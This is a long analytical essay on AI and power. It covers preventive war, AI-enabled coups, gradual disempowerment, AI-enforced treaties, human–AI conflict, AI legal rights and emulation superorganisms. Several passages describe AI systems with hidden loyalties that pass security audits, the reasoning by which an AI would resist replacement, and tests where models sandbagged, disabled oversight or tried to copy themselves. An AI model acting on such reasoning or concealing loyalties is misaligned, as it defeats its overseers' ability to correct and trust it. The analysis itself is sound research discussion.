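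Tying hands looks better, because a state is penalised only if it breaks its word. A president could, for example, make a public promise and suffer at home and abroad for breaking it. But American voters might forgive a broken promise to a foreign rival if the United States gained from it, and other countries might no longer be able to punish a state that dominated them. Reducible costs avoid some of these difficulties. The United States could place assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the United States kept its promise. If breaking the promise was worth 90 more than keeping it, the deposit would have to exceed 90. The third party would also have to be able to withhold the deposit from a country with overwhelming power.

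Patell and Guest call the underlying difficulty the power shift problem. A signal has to influence what the United States would do after AI had made it much stronger, when a sum that seems enormous today might be trivial. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a country's intentions change. A rival may trust the current president but fear the next one, or expect that anyone who came close to complete dominance would start to want it. Larger penalties help with the power shift problem, but addressing the type shift problem requires a promise that binds people who did not make it and may never have agreed with it.

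A foreclosure guarantee would avoid both problems by making trampling impossible. The United States could build AI that lacked the abilities needed for trampling, or that refused to help with it even when the government asked. Developers don't yet know how to make such refusals reliable, and anyone with access to a model's internal settings can cheaply remove many of them. A rival would need to confirm that the known systems were safe and that there were no secret ones. Even an AI system that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help to build a successor that did not refuse. A method that could control how all future systems behave would also be dangerous, because someone could use it to make bad principles permanent.

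For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest combining weaker measures. The US government could keep talking to its rivals, choose officials and procedures that make aggression harder, and encourage developers to write respect for national sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. None of these would satisfy a rival that was certain the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and use it.

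But real governments are seldom that certain, and this uncertainty is the best argument for restraint. In the worked case, suppose B thinks A might rise and exploit its strength, but isn't sure. If A does not, B keeps receiving what its present strength would earn it, worth 3.6 over the last nine periods. B then keeps the peace if it puts the chance that A does both below one in six.

Suppose that B sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that A would get it in that case, and an 80 per cent chance that A would then use it against B. The combined chance of all three is 20 per cent, which is high enough for B to attack. If A's restraint lowered the last figure to 50 per cent, the combined chance would fall to 12.5 per cent and B would wait, so even a promise that B only half believed would prevent the war. B might still attack later if an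 AI breakthrough removed its doubts about the technology or an election in A brought a more aggressive leader to power.

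## Who would hold power inside a country?

A country's promises hold only if its next government keeps them, and AI could change who governs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* notes that a state might win an AI race and then become unstable at home. A politician, general or company executive could use AI to seize power. Ordinary people could also lose their influence without anyone seizing power, if governments and companies stopped needing them.

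### Why rulers have needed other people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) builds on the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them for labour, taxes and soldiers. A government that wanted productive workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. It also needed most people to comply willingly, since no government can force everyone to pay taxes all the time. Dictators can manage with less goodwill, but they still need police and soldiers who follow orders.

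Coups show how much can depend on those people. The Soviet hardliners who tried to take over in August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but their coup collapsed within three days, after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of them were slow to act, lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law, and he lifted it after about six hours. This protection often fails, though. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, the government replaced him and went ahead with the crackdown.

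Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, each with an 80 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, all ten obey with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If machines that always obey replace eight of them, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64 per cent. Real commanders watch one another and tend to join the side they expect to win, so 11 per cent may be too low. But a plotter with obedient machines would also look more likely to win, which could persuade the other two commanders to obey.

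Workers have power for a similar reason: others lose money when they stop working. Suppose an economy produces 1 with its workers and m without them, and that workers and owners split the difference equally. The workers then get

(1 − m)/2.

Suppose an economy produces 1 unit of output with its workers and 0.2 with machines alone, and the workers can bargain for half the difference, which is 0.4. If better machines raise output to 10 with the workers and 9.9 without them, half the difference is only 0.05, an eighth of what the workers got before. They might still receive dividends or welfare payments, but they could no longer secure this income by threatening to strike.

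### Seizing power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes how one person or a small group could exploit this change, even in an established democracy. Its scenarios involve AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks that matter for taking power, such as designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking. Davidson also discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

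The simplest danger is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Each replacement might look like ordinary modernisation, and the leader would not have to break the law until nobody was left to refuse an illegal order. AI workers could also keep the economy running during a general strike. An army of emulations copied from one loyal officer would create much the same problem.

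Hidden loyalties in AI systems could give power to someone who has no formal authority over the army. A senior person at an AI company might have a system trained to serve the company's customers in every test but to serve that person when it mattered. Military robots with such a loyalty could pass their security checks and turn against the government only after it had deployed them. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

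A few executives or officials with exclusive access to the best systems could also use them to find weaknesses in their opponents' plans, break into networks and develop weapons until they were strong enough to take over. Their systems would have to be far more capable than everyone else's, which is more likely during an intelligence explosion than at today's pace of progress. A group that took power this way might then try to dominate other countries.

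Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for AI companies and governments. The main ones answer different mechanisms, and each has a weakness:

| Mechanism | Main safeguards | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal AI workforces | Rules that make official AI systems follow the law instead of one person; several independent suppliers | The leader may be able to change the rules or choose the suppliers |
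| Hidden loyalties | Outside audits of AI systems and how developers train them; protection against tampering | Auditors may miss a loyalty that shows itself only in rare situations |
| Exclusive access | Sharing the best systems with several institutions; outside oversight of what developers have and how they use it | More people gain access to dangerous abilities |

Copies of one AI model are likely to behave alike, which makes these safeguards more important. If one robot soldier refuses an illegal order, thousands of others probably will too. An AI army that reliably followed the law could therefore be harder to use in a coup than a human army, in which a plotter can look for willing units. But a hidden loyalty in the model could bring the whole force over to the plotter's side at once, unless the government had bought its robots from several suppliers.

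Coups have been rare in rich democracies, partly because soldiers are reluctant to take part. That record is reassuring about the near future, but it is much weaker evidence about a state whose soldiers are machines. Davidson and colleagues make a good case that AI would remove an important obstacle to coups. It is harder to say how many leaders would then attempt one.

Anyone who entrusted the army to AI systems and got rid of the people who could restrain them would take a risk, because an AI system with aims of its own might then keep power for itself. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because they rule by threats and appeals to loyalty, which don't work on machines, and because automation will leave more of their citizens unemployed and disaffected. This is plausible if the ruler loses control of the machines, but if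 they obey, the ruler has little to fear from the citizens.

### Losing power without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. People influence large institutions deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but also without trying to, because institutions can't run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence matters more and is easy to overlook, because no one has ever seen a society without it.

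Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Companies mostly serve human wants because people have money, which they get mostly because companies need their work. If AI did the work, income would go to whoever owned the AI. A company that insisted on having people check every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Employers would also have a reason to prefer software, because the taxes they pay and the safety rules they follow for human workers don't apply to it. Students and employers would stop investing in skills they expected AI to make worthless, which would make people easier to replace.

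Wages could be a poor warning sign that people are losing economic power. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. Even after that collapse, people might stay rich through shares or government payments, but lose their say over what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and some people would struggle to afford necessities even as the economy boomed.

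The cultural channel is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on most ideas, a harmful ideology could survive after ruining its human followers. It might also spread before people learned to resist it.

The early evidence for this is thin. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Kulveit and colleagues see this as a cultural pattern that spread partly because machines reproduce it easily, though they say it did little harm. People also spread it because they found it entertaining, so although it shows that machines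 can help preserve an idea, it doesn't show that the idea can survive without people.

A government that taxed AI companies would depend less on its citizens' prosperity. AI surveillance could let it anticipate protests and stop them early, and citizens would then lose revolution as a last resort. AI might also draft and interpret laws that people could not understand without using AI themselves. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

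Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, culture and the state can run in either direction, so a healthy part of society could repair an unhealthy one or be harmed by it. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people could likewise lobby for rules that speed up the replacement, which would give them more money for lobbying.

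Redistribution is the obvious remedy for lost wages. A government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. Citizens would then rely on the government for their living, even though it would no longer need their work or taxes. The payments would solve the economic problem only as long as the government chose to continue them.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar process, in which people hand over authority through small decisions that each save time or money, and then need more AI to keep up with what AI already does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence and delegation amount to permanent disempowerment only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining influence. A society that let AI run its power grid and courts might still be able to take them back if enough people knew how and the law allowed it.

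*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while society is in turmoil. Unrest or a collapse in consumer spending could slow the construction of chip factories and data centres. This objection is strong against scenarios in which society breaks down. It is weaker against the milder version, in which output grows and people live well but no longer decide much.

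### How far the comparison with oil states goes

Kulveit and colleagues' main historical parallel is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil instead of taxes. Its government can share out the money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and citizens who pay little tax have less leverage to demand a say. Saudi Arabia, for example, has no elected national parliament.

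*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI, uses the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. The Gulf states are better examples of how a government can make its citizens well off for decades without giving them the power to remove it.

Oil alone does not determine a country's politics. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it remains one. Scholars still disagree about how much oil damages democracy, since many oil producers were autocracies before they were rich. An established democracy that came to depend on AI income would at first resemble Norway more than Saudi Arabia. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so we cannot learn from Norway what would happen if a state no longer needed its people's work or taxes.

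The comparison with oil states understates the danger in one respect, because those states still need some workers. In 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike, which cut off much of the Shah's revenue and helped to bring him down. A government with AI workers and AI police might have no such group to fear. But the comparison also overstates how much governments would gain, because a state can easily take control of an oil field, whereas income from AI would go first to private companies, some of them abroad. Governments might have to bargain with these companies, which could then gain much of the power that citizens lost.

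Oil states are therefore evidence that a government becomes less accountable when it stops relying on taxpayers, but much weaker evidence that accountability would disappear.

### Could law, competition and voters keep people in charge?

Property law might let people keep the benefits of AI even if they did none of the work. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation" that AI systems would run but identifiable humans would own. The corporation could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Because AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, a court could influence their behaviour by threatening to take these away. The owners would receive the profits, and people in general would keep the power to vote, regulate and redistribute.

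This would help courts, which can't punish an AI system they can't identify. But it relies on a government that enforces the law in people's interest, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that will last. Property has not always protected its owners' power, either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with far more property than most people own today and still lost ground to entrepreneurs.

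Competition between AI companies makes a coup harder, because no single group has the best systems to itself. But it also speeds up gradual disempowerment, because each company has to automate as fast as its rivals. A monopolist could keep people in charge of decisions without falling behind, though it wouldn't have to.

Voters could respond by taxing AI and sharing the proceeds. *Position* argues that they should do this soon, before governments lose the incentive to care about citizens. That argument is sound, since voters have more leverage while the state still needs them. But a later government could repeal the tax or keep the money. Shares that citizens own outright might be harder to take away than an annual payment, but a government that no longer feared its citizens could take the shares too.

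AI could also help people watch their rulers. In a 2024 essay quoted in *One Person, One Bot* (2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that a country using AI well could be "a stronger protector of individual freedom", though he thought people would have to fight for this. *One Person, One Bot* calls such hopes inspiring but warns that they also promote the interests of the companies that own the technology. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent each person's interests fast enough to keep up with automated politics. A delegate could, for example, read a thousand-page bill overnight and summarize it for its user. This would benefit citizens only if the delegate served its user and not its maker, so it would need the same audits for hidden loyalties as a military robot.

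*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes extending checks and balances by treating some AI systems as a fourth actor alongside the people, the state and businesses, and designing institutions so that each can restrain the others. The proposal is limited to liberal democracies with market economies, so it would do least for countries whose rulers had already removed the existing checks.

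Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes and requiring human oversight of the most critical ones. They expect such limits to delay the process at best, because companies would look for ways around them and a country that kept strict limits might fall behind one that did not. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. Their argument is convincing about which way incentives would push, but it does not establish that voters would fail to act while they still could.

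### The danger of spreading control too widely

The natural protection against a coup is to share the best AI among several groups, so that no single group has it to itself. But some of those groups might use it for mass murder or lose control of it.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a given institution would be willing to use a powerful system for something catastrophic. If one institution has sole control, the risk is 10 per cent. If five institutions share control of a single system and three must approve any dangerous use, and their intentions are independent, the risk falls to 0.9 per cent. But if each of the five has its own copy and can act alone, the risk that at least one misuses it is

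1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41,

or 41 per cent. Sharing the right to approve makes misuse less likely, whereas handing out copies makes it more likely.

Separate copies still have an advantage, because their holders can resist one another. If one of the five used its AI to attack the government with drones, the other four could use theirs to defend the government. But if it released an engineered virus, they might not be able to respond in time. Handing out copies therefore works better against attempts to rule people than against attempts to kill them, and how much better depends on how far AI favours attack over defence in each field.

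Joint control leaves the most powerful system in one place, so anyone who broke the approval mechanism would control all of it. Three institutions could also take too long to agree in an emergency.

A compromise would be to share some abilities more widely than others. Courts, legislatures and opposition parties could have the best AI for auditing, legal analysis and defending networks, while very few people had access to systems that could help design a pathogen. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing with several institutions, which is far less risky than publishing a model for anyone to download. These abilities may be hard to separate, since a system that understands biology well enough to check a laboratory's safety may also understand how to make a weapon. Restrictions may also not last if open models keep catching up, so governments would have to use the delay to prepare defences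 such as faster vaccine production.

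## Could advanced AI help rivals make agreements that hold?

Advanced AI might give rival states an enforcer that both sides trust, which they have always lacked. In the worked example of preventive war, B attacks because nothing can hold A to its promise once A is stronger. B would have less reason to attack if AI systems could compare both sides' military secrets without passing them on, check that both were keeping a treaty, and act against whichever side broke it.

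### An enforcer above states

*Freeing Thucydides* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that advanced AI could help rivals make agreements that hold. The title refers to the Thucydides trap, the danger of war when a rising power frightens an established one, as Athens frightened Sparta. The essay credits Buck Shlegeris with the idea that AI could end such traps and presents the argument as speculative.

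People inside a state can rely on contracts because the state punishes anyone who breaks them. Independent powers have occasionally created an enforcer above themselves. The American states handed control of armed force to a federal government, and the members of the European Union gave up part of their sovereignty. But rival great powers have never trusted a global institution with their weapons. They might trust an AI system if its builders could guarantee that it would follow fixed rules indefinitely. Each power could then give up its arms in return for the best settlement it could get, and spend the savings on something else. The result would be a singleton created without conquest.

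For this to work, AI systems must be able to construct the deal, and people must trust them. *Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that the first condition could fail if governments forbid their systems to bargain, or if one side values the other's losses for their own sake. Verification is a more serious difficulty. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, don't by themselves show how it will act. One side could secretly sabotage a jointly trained system, and any tool for checking the system needs checking too. The essay replies that rivals need only enough verification to make a deal better than the alternative. They could jointly train the AI that enforces the deal, inspect each other's systems, or keep the weights in joint custody.

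The worked case gives a rough estimate of how much B must trust the enforcer. B expects 4 from attacking at once. Suppose A offers B half of each period's benefit, and B believes the enforcer will hold A to this with probability r. If the enforcer fails, B gets nothing after the first period. Keeping the peace is then worth 0.5 + 4.5r to B, which is more than 4 if r is above 78 per cent. If A offered 60 per cent of each period's benefit, the most it would give up rather than fight, B would need to be only 63 per cent sure. Developers can't yet justify even that much confidence in how a powerful system would behave once it controlled an army.

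Leaders may come to trust AI systems more easily than now seems likely, because they will already depend on AI for critical work as armies and economies become more automated. Those same systems would negotiate the deal and explain why it was better than war or falling decisively behind. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that small agreements will come first and quickly lead to broader ones.

Its claims about timing are much more tentative. A billion trustworthy systems of human-level ability might be enough, but trust could take a long time to build, and one actor might gain a decisive advantage in the meantime. Rapid change also makes commitment problems worse, although it gives rivals more reason to negotiate. One reader objects that higher stakes could just as easily lead to war, because neither side could bear the risk of losing, and asks why AI should improve coordination before it lets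 someone take everything. Timing is the weakest point in the argument, because AI that can plan a surprise attack may well arrive before AI that both sides would trust with their weapons.

The settlement might not be fair, since it would reflect the balance of power at the time. If AI systems were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could agree to take everyone else's share, and an enforcer that never died could make the arrangement permanent.

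### Why capable AI systems might still fight

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Center on Long-Term Risk) examines how rational AGIs could end up with an outcome that all of them consider worse than some alternative. AGIs might be better than people at removing two of the usual causes of such outcomes, secrecy and broken promises.

If every side can prove how strong it is, the strongest has a reason to do so. Staying silent then suggests that a side is not the strongest, so the next strongest has a reason to prove its strength too, and so on. This process stops if the proof would also reveal a weakness or a secret weapon. In that case, a side with a secret weapon could wait to reveal it until its rival had bound itself not to exploit what it learned. The two could then settle their dispute with a lottery that gave each side the same chance of winning as a war would. The sides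 could also let copies of their systems inspect one another and report only what the bargain required. To make a promise binding, they could build a successor whose goal was to carry out the treaty.

These methods may come too late, because AI systems might be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect one another or design such a successor. Even if they could do both, a side that stopped to do the work might fall dangerously far behind. There may also be permanent limits, because a very complex system's willingness to fight could depend on too many things for anyone to summarise or check.

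Perfectly credible promises could themselves cause a war. Suppose that two equal sides are dividing a prize worth 1 and that each expects 0.4 from fighting. Each can stay flexible or bind itself irrevocably to accept no less than 0.55, without knowing what the other has done. Two flexible sides get 0.5 each. A committed side gets 0.55 from a flexible one, which keeps 0.45, but two committed sides have to fight. If q is the chance that the other side stays flexible, commitment pays when

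0.55q + 0.4(1 − q) > 0.5q + 0.45(1 − q), or q > 1/2.

If each side thinks the other will probably be flexible, both commit and each gets 0.4. Better ways to make promises believable would not help, because the problem is that neither side can back down.

Clifton suggests adding fallback rules, such as a promise to try a different bargaining procedure if the original demands clash. Developers could also give an AI system a surrogate goal, so that it responds to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, just as it would to a threat against something its owner cares about. An extortionist could then make the harmless threat instead, and nobody would suffer if it were carried out.

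Some AI systems might also want to hurt their rivals. Clifton thinks pure spite is unlikely, but training could produce a milder form if developers rewarded systems for beating their opponents instead of for doing well. If each side would lose 0.1 in a war, and side A values side B's losses half as much as its own gains, A counts its net loss as only 0.05. If both sides valued each other's losses as much as their own gains, no settlement would be better for both than war.

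Even if perfect tools for making commitments would bring peace, a partial improvement in AI's ability to make them could be dangerous, because actors whose threats are more believable may make more threats.

### A cartel to keep military AI recognisable

A more modest proposal is ordinary arms control, which would leave weapons under the control of states. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that it can work for AI, because civilian and military systems are hard to tell apart. With small changes, a drone network that monitors crops could find targets on a battlefield. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's military forces, but to inspect an AI model properly, they would probably need its algorithms and training data, which could expose both military and commercial secrets.

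Vaynman and Volpe therefore want states to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI instead of trying to limit AI itself. Policy has created such differences before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos, while the space rockets stayed above ground, so an observer could easily tell them apart. Military AI could similarly carry a digital watermark, run on special chips and isolated networks, and explain its decisions in a form that people can check.

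A cartel of leading states and companies would set these standards and require other countries to follow them in exchange for military AI or security guarantees. Vaynman and Volpe base the idea on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports and place tighter restrictions on outsiders. They think a cartel is more realistic than enforcement by the United States alone, which has not stopped Chinese companies from building competitive models. Companies might join to win government contracts, get help with enforcement, or avoid exclusion. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because being shut out of regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

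A watermark can show that a system is military, but a system without one could still be military too. To catch cheating, inspectors would have to examine unmarked systems, which would again risk exposing secrets. AI inspectors might reduce that risk if they could read a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules.

Vaynman and Volpe also concede that states will cheat unless a secret advantage would be small and brief, and the first state with AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. Their cartel therefore suits a long competition between nearly equal states. It would offer little protection during an intelligence explosion, when even a short secret lead might give a state a large advantage.

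### Would trade still restrain conquest?

States also keep the peace because war would disrupt their trade, and AI could weaken that restraint. Most of a rich country's income now comes from people's work. An invader can take the land and factories, but it can't easily make a hostile population work well, so it usually does better to trade. If machines did nearly all the work, people would live on income from property, which is easier to take. The invader could run the captured machines with its own AI systems and keep the goods it used to buy.

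Suppose a country produces 100 a year, 60 from people's work and 40 from land and machines. A conqueror that gets nothing out of unwilling workers gains 40. If holding the country costs 50 a year and the conqueror also loses 10 in trade, it is 20 worse off. If AI cuts the share that depends on people's work to 5, the conqueror gains 95 and, with the same costs, is 35 better off.

The result depends heavily on the cost of fighting. Robot soldiers might make an occupation cheaper, but defenders could wipe software and wreck chip factories before losing them. If the defender had nuclear weapons, a change in what an invader could seize would hardly matter. A country that can build machines quickly has less reason to steal them. If its stock of machines doubles every year, seizing an equal stock from a rival saves it only one year of growth. Land, minerals and energy would be more tempting, because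 a conqueror could not simply make more of them.

Oil is a partial precedent because it brings in a lot of income with few workers. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove it out, and the retreating Iraqis set fire to more than 600 oil wells. Kuwait had no nuclear weapons, but powerful countries defended it. The argument that AI would make conquest profitable is therefore strongest when the target has neither nuclear weapons nor powerful defenders, and much weaker when the target is the United States or China.

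### When AI systems are a party to the dispute

An AI system with goals of its own might bargain for itself instead of for a state. Goldstein argues that people and AI systems of about equal power would then be at significant risk of going to war. The systems could fight without a government, as rebels do in a civil war. In July 2026, AI agents carried out a coordinated attack that nobody had authorised.

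People and AI systems would probably disagree about which side was stronger. It is difficult to measure what AI systems can do, and there would be no earlier wars between people and AI to learn from. Biological weapons would not work on computers, and much of the fighting might be over information and networks instead of land. People might also refuse to believe that machines could win. Suppose that a war would destroy a fifth of what was at stake. People who were certain of victory would expect 0.8 from fighting. If the AI systems put their own chance of winning above 25 per cent, they would expect more than 0.2, and no division could give both sides as much as they expected from war.

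Any deal would also have to survive rapid growth in the AI systems' abilities. More data and computing power tend to make AI more capable, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems might improve themselves. The obvious compromises would also change the balance of power. A system allowed to improve itself a little would be harder for people to resist later, and one that accepted an off switch would lose much of its ability to enforce the rest of the deal.

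A limited war might also be hard to keep limited. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side does better by showing restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human enemies can form such expectations because they share obvious stopping points, such as a shoreline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Each also has cities and civilians to lose. AI systems may have no cities or civilians of their own, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

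Goldstein proposes four remedies. Better tests and research into how models work internally would help people and AI systems agree about how strong each side is. Limits on AI progress, particularly on self-improvement, would slow the shift in power. Making AI systems more like people would give both sides similar things to protect. He suggests giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each city with a computing cluster people would destroy if the city were attacked. AI systems could also take part in democratic politics, since democracies very rarely fight each other.

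Better measurement is the most useful of these, because it would help whatever goals the systems had. Limiting progress would require rival developers to cooperate, which is difficult during a race. Democracy would be hard to extend to software that can copy itself, because if each copy had a vote, whoever had the most computers would win elections. The evidence that democracies stay at peace with one another also comes entirely from human societies.

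Goldstein also suggests building AI systems with many different designs, so that they would find it hard to act together against people. But the same variety would make a peace deal harder to reach, because no system could promise that the others would keep it.

### Peace through small contracts

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems the right to hold property, make contracts and sue for damages. Corporations already have these rights. The proposal goes further than the algorithmic corporation, which would have human owners.

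Under present law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If the system shared 40 per cent of the company's goals, the company would want to replace it with one that shared 80 per cent. The system would have a reason to resist, since it could not pursue its goals after being shut down, and its resistance would give the company and the government more reason to act against it. In tests, researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some responded by making deliberate mistakes, trying to disable oversight or trying to copy themselves elsewhere. Such tests are weak evidence of how a system would behave in ordinary use, but they show that models can already act on this reasoning.

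Salib and Goldstein conclude that people and AI systems would probably face a prisoner's dilemma. For example, suppose mutual peace is worth 5 to each side and open conflict 2, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 8 and the victim gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening to punish the AI system would do little to deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down. A legal right not to be shut down might not be enough either. People could not credibly promise to respect that right as AI grew stronger, and any benefit to one side would come at the other's expense.

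Contracts between people and AI systems can leave both sides better off. People might, for example, give a system computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. No court could enforce a mutual promise not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed could not sue, but courts could enforce billions of small exchanges. The profits expected from those exchanges would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

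If future trade added 10 to the value of peace in the illustration, mutual peace would be worth 15, compared with 8 for a surprise attack. But a side that expected an attack would still do better to fight. Trade would therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Each side would keep the peace if it thought the other was at least 23 per cent likely to do the same. If trade added only 4, that likelihood would have to be more than 67 per cent.

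Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would not solve every problem. Their plan works only while people have something worth buying. They argue that this could remain true even if AI were better at everything, because people might keep a comparative advantage in tasks that would take too much of the AI's time. A system that earned $1,000 an hour designing chips would gain by paying a person $10 for an hour of simpler work. But if it could run another copy of itself to do the same work for $1, it would have no reason to pay the person more than that. The argument therefore depends on AI labour staying scarce. Property rights could also speed up gradual disempowerment, since AI systems could legally build up wealth and use it to influence companies and governments.

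### What a stronger system would offer

A settlement that avoided war could still be terrible for people. An AI system that cared only about its own goals would offer them no more than it would lose by fighting them. In the earlier lopsided case, the weaker side could get at most 2 per cent of what was at stake. Even at Bangladesh's population density, more than eight billion people would need about 4 per cent of the world's land to live on, and farming now uses about a third of all land. Two per cent of a much larger future economy might be a fortune, but people would first have to survive the years in which a growing AI system most wanted their land and energy.

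People could demand more if they could make war more damaging to the system, for instance by arranging for data centres and power stations to shut down or self-destruct after an attack. That threat would endanger people who depended on the same power stations, and it would weaken as the system spread to more places. The system would also have reason to doubt a promise from humanity as a whole, since governments often disagree and later ones might not feel bound by it. People would have their best chance of a tolerable settlement early on, while they could still do the system serious damage or switch it off.

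## What would whole-brain emulation change?

An emulation would start with one person's memories and motives, so it might be easier to understand and bargain with than an AI trained from scratch. But whoever ran the emulation could copy it, test the copies and reset them to an earlier state, like any other program. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would therefore favour superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations that act as one agent and whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group.

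### Why copies might sacrifice themselves

People are at their best for only part of the day. An employer could save an emulation's state when it was rested and alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when it finished. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for work that takes less than about an hour. For a longer job, one copy could study the background for a week, and the employer could then save that copy's state and start new copies from it for each short task.

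Copying would also let a company teach a million copies of one emulation by different methods, start the next round from those that learned most, and delete the rest. The company could also alter the copies' software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Most of these changes would probably damage the mind, but a few might improve it, and the improvements would build up from one round to the next.

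All this requires emulations that accept deletion. Most people might not, but developers could choose whom to scan. Some people believe they survive as long as a close enough copy does. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought the person would survive, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. Someone who expected to survive through a copy might see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking, provided a copy from the night before carried on. Other people might care more about a cause than about their own survival, as some soldiers do. The survey is weak evidence of how anyone would behave when facing deletion, but developers would need only a few willing people, since they could copy each one as often as they liked.

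An owner could select for loyalty in the same way. The owner could tempt copies in staged situations, examine their software and keep a version that passed every test. A loyal copy might still change its mind as it gained experience, so the owner would replace it after a limited time with a fresh copy from the same saved state.

Market competition could then drive out ordinary emulations. As long as an emulation earned more than its computer cost to rent, someone would have a reason to make another copy, so wages would fall to the cost of the hardware. Suppose that renting a computer costs $1 an hour and an ordinary emulation earns the same amount. A superorganism that gets 10 per cent more work from the same computer can pay up to $1.10. Once it bids the rent above $1, ordinary emulations that live on their wages can't afford to keep running.

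A government could forbid such practices, but its economy would then grow more slowly than that of a country that allowed them. Shulman draws on economic models in which emulations double the size of an economy every few weeks. If two countries' economies started out equal, and one doubled every three weeks and the other every four, the first would be 20 times as large as the second after a year. The slower country would be under great pressure to drop its rules.

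### Control, war and treaties

A government could fill its army, police and civil service with copies of one carefully tested mind, so it would no longer depend on the kind of reluctant soldiers who have stopped coups in the past. Shulman imagines that it might have one such copy for every other resident. It could use them to keep people from building weapons of mass destruction, to protect a liberal constitution, or to make a dictatorship permanent. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* adds that emulations would not age or die, so the values of whoever ruled through them could last a very long time. But whatever turned one copy against its ruler would probably turn the others too, as with an army of identical AI systems.

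Superorganisms could also weaken nuclear deterrence. In Shulman's example, whichever of two powers strikes first destroys the other completely but loses 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. That would be a catastrophe for people who want to live, but a superorganism might regard it as no worse than its routine deletions, since it could restore the lost members once it had built more computers. If it doubled every three weeks, it would regain its original size in about ten weeks.

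Retaliation would do more lasting damage than the example suggests, because it would also destroy power stations and chip factories, which backups cannot restore. If the rebuilding economy doubled only every two years, recovery would take almost seven years, and a third power that had once been the attacker's equal would be ten times as strong as the attacker when rebuilding began. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that if emulations lived in a few giant cities, a few large bombs could kill them all. Copies stored elsewhere might preserve their minds, but those copies could do nothing without computers to run them. A superorganism that cared little about its members would still care about its power to act, so deterrence would fail only if it expected to recover before anyone could exploit its weakness.

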